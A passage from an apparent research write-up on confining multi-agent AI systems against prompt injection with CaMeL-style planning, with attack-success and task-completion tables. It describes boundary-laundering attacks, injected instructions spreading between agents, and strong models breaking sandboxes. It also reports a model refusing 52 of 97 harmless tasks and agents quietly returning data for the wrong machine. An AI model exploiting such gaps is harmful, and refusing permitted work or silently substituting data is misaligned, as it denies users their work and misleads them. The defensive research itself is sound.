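| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
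| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Securing each agent separately stopped nearly all attacks. The gap between 0.2% and 0.0% comes from only about nine successful attacks, all of them cases of boundary laundering. The low number is only weak reassurance, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed texts that weren't written to exploit agent boundaries. An attacker who knew how the system was arranged could aim a text at the last planner in the chain. The counterexample and the proof are therefore better evidence of the danger than the 0.2%.

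Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also covers only agents arranged in a tree, so it doesn't cover agents that share a memory, leave each other messages or communicate in loops. An agent with several parents would be another problem if it remembered earlier conversations, since those may contain untrusted text. The software also builds on CaMeL's interpreter, which misses some ways one value can depend on another, so the check on messages could let a forbidden one through.

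Matsuoka describes another way in which a whole system can be less safe than its parts. Suppose a malicious instruction can spread between agents, and each infected agent infects 0.6 others in its own department on average. Within one department the outbreak dies out, because each round is smaller than the last. If each infected agent also infects an average of 0.5 agents in a second department, and that department has the same rates, the total is 1.1 per agent and the outbreak grows, so testing each department separately would miss the danger. Matsuoka's own example, which also uses assumed rates, comes to 1.092, and falls to 0.381 once the agents are better isolated and less able to store what they receive.

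Guarantees that hold for a single agent don't automatically hold for a system of several. A developer has to keep instructions separate from data on every channel between agents, and so far a worked-out method exists only for the simplest arrangement.

### Whether confinement gets cheaper

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured usefulness when there were no attacks, and found that stronger models generally handled confinement better. They tested the models on their version of AgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks involving industrial equipment. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed without CaMeL and with multi-CaMeL.

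| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo version, no CaMeL | AgentDojo version, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, kept between 76% and 91% of their original score. The other three kept between 26% and 67%. Most of the loss came from running CaMeL in each agent. The separate channel for data accounted for a further loss of 3.2 percentage points on average on AssetOpsBench and 8.7 on the AgentDojo version.

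The trend is encouraging but uneven. On AssetOpsBench, confinement lowered Fable 5's score by 20.5 points and GPT-5.5's by only 8.0, though the two did about equally well without it. On the AgentDojo version, Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. The data cover five models, with margins of error of up to about ten points either way, so they can show a general direction but not a rate of improvement.

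The tests also left out data-flow policies, whose drawbacks seem to shrink much less as models improve. Most of the remaining failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. In some, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a similar machine or similar dates. The program that called the agent was already written, so it continued with the wrong data. A user might not notice such a failure, which makes it worse than an outright refusal.

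The main objection is that people give better models harder jobs. If a planner correctly predicts what each step will return 99% of the time, a plan of five steps works 95% of the time (0.99⁵), but a plan of 100 steps works only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the longer plan to work 95% of the time, the planner would have to be right about each step 99.95% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a good plan includes fallbacks, but longer tasks can easily cancel the gains from better planning. CaMeL's poor results on tasks with dozens of tool calls are consistent with this.

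Companies are also selling their models for long, open-ended work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises large software migrations and a formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Earlier in the year, Anthropic promoted a research result that Mythos 5 produced with "only high-level human input", and OpenAI tells customers they can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgement. A developer who fixes every step in advance gives up much of what these customers are paying for, which a competitor may still offer.

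For a job that stays the same, such as paying invoices, confinement should reduce performance less and less as planners improve. For the newest and longest jobs, fixed plans may never work as well as an unconfined agent. Some of these jobs are still safe to give to a model because ordinary software can check the result. For example, a proof checker can verify a formal proof however the model found it. Where no such check exists, developers' main option is to limit what the agent can access, so safety depends on a sandbox that the strongest models are the most likely to break.
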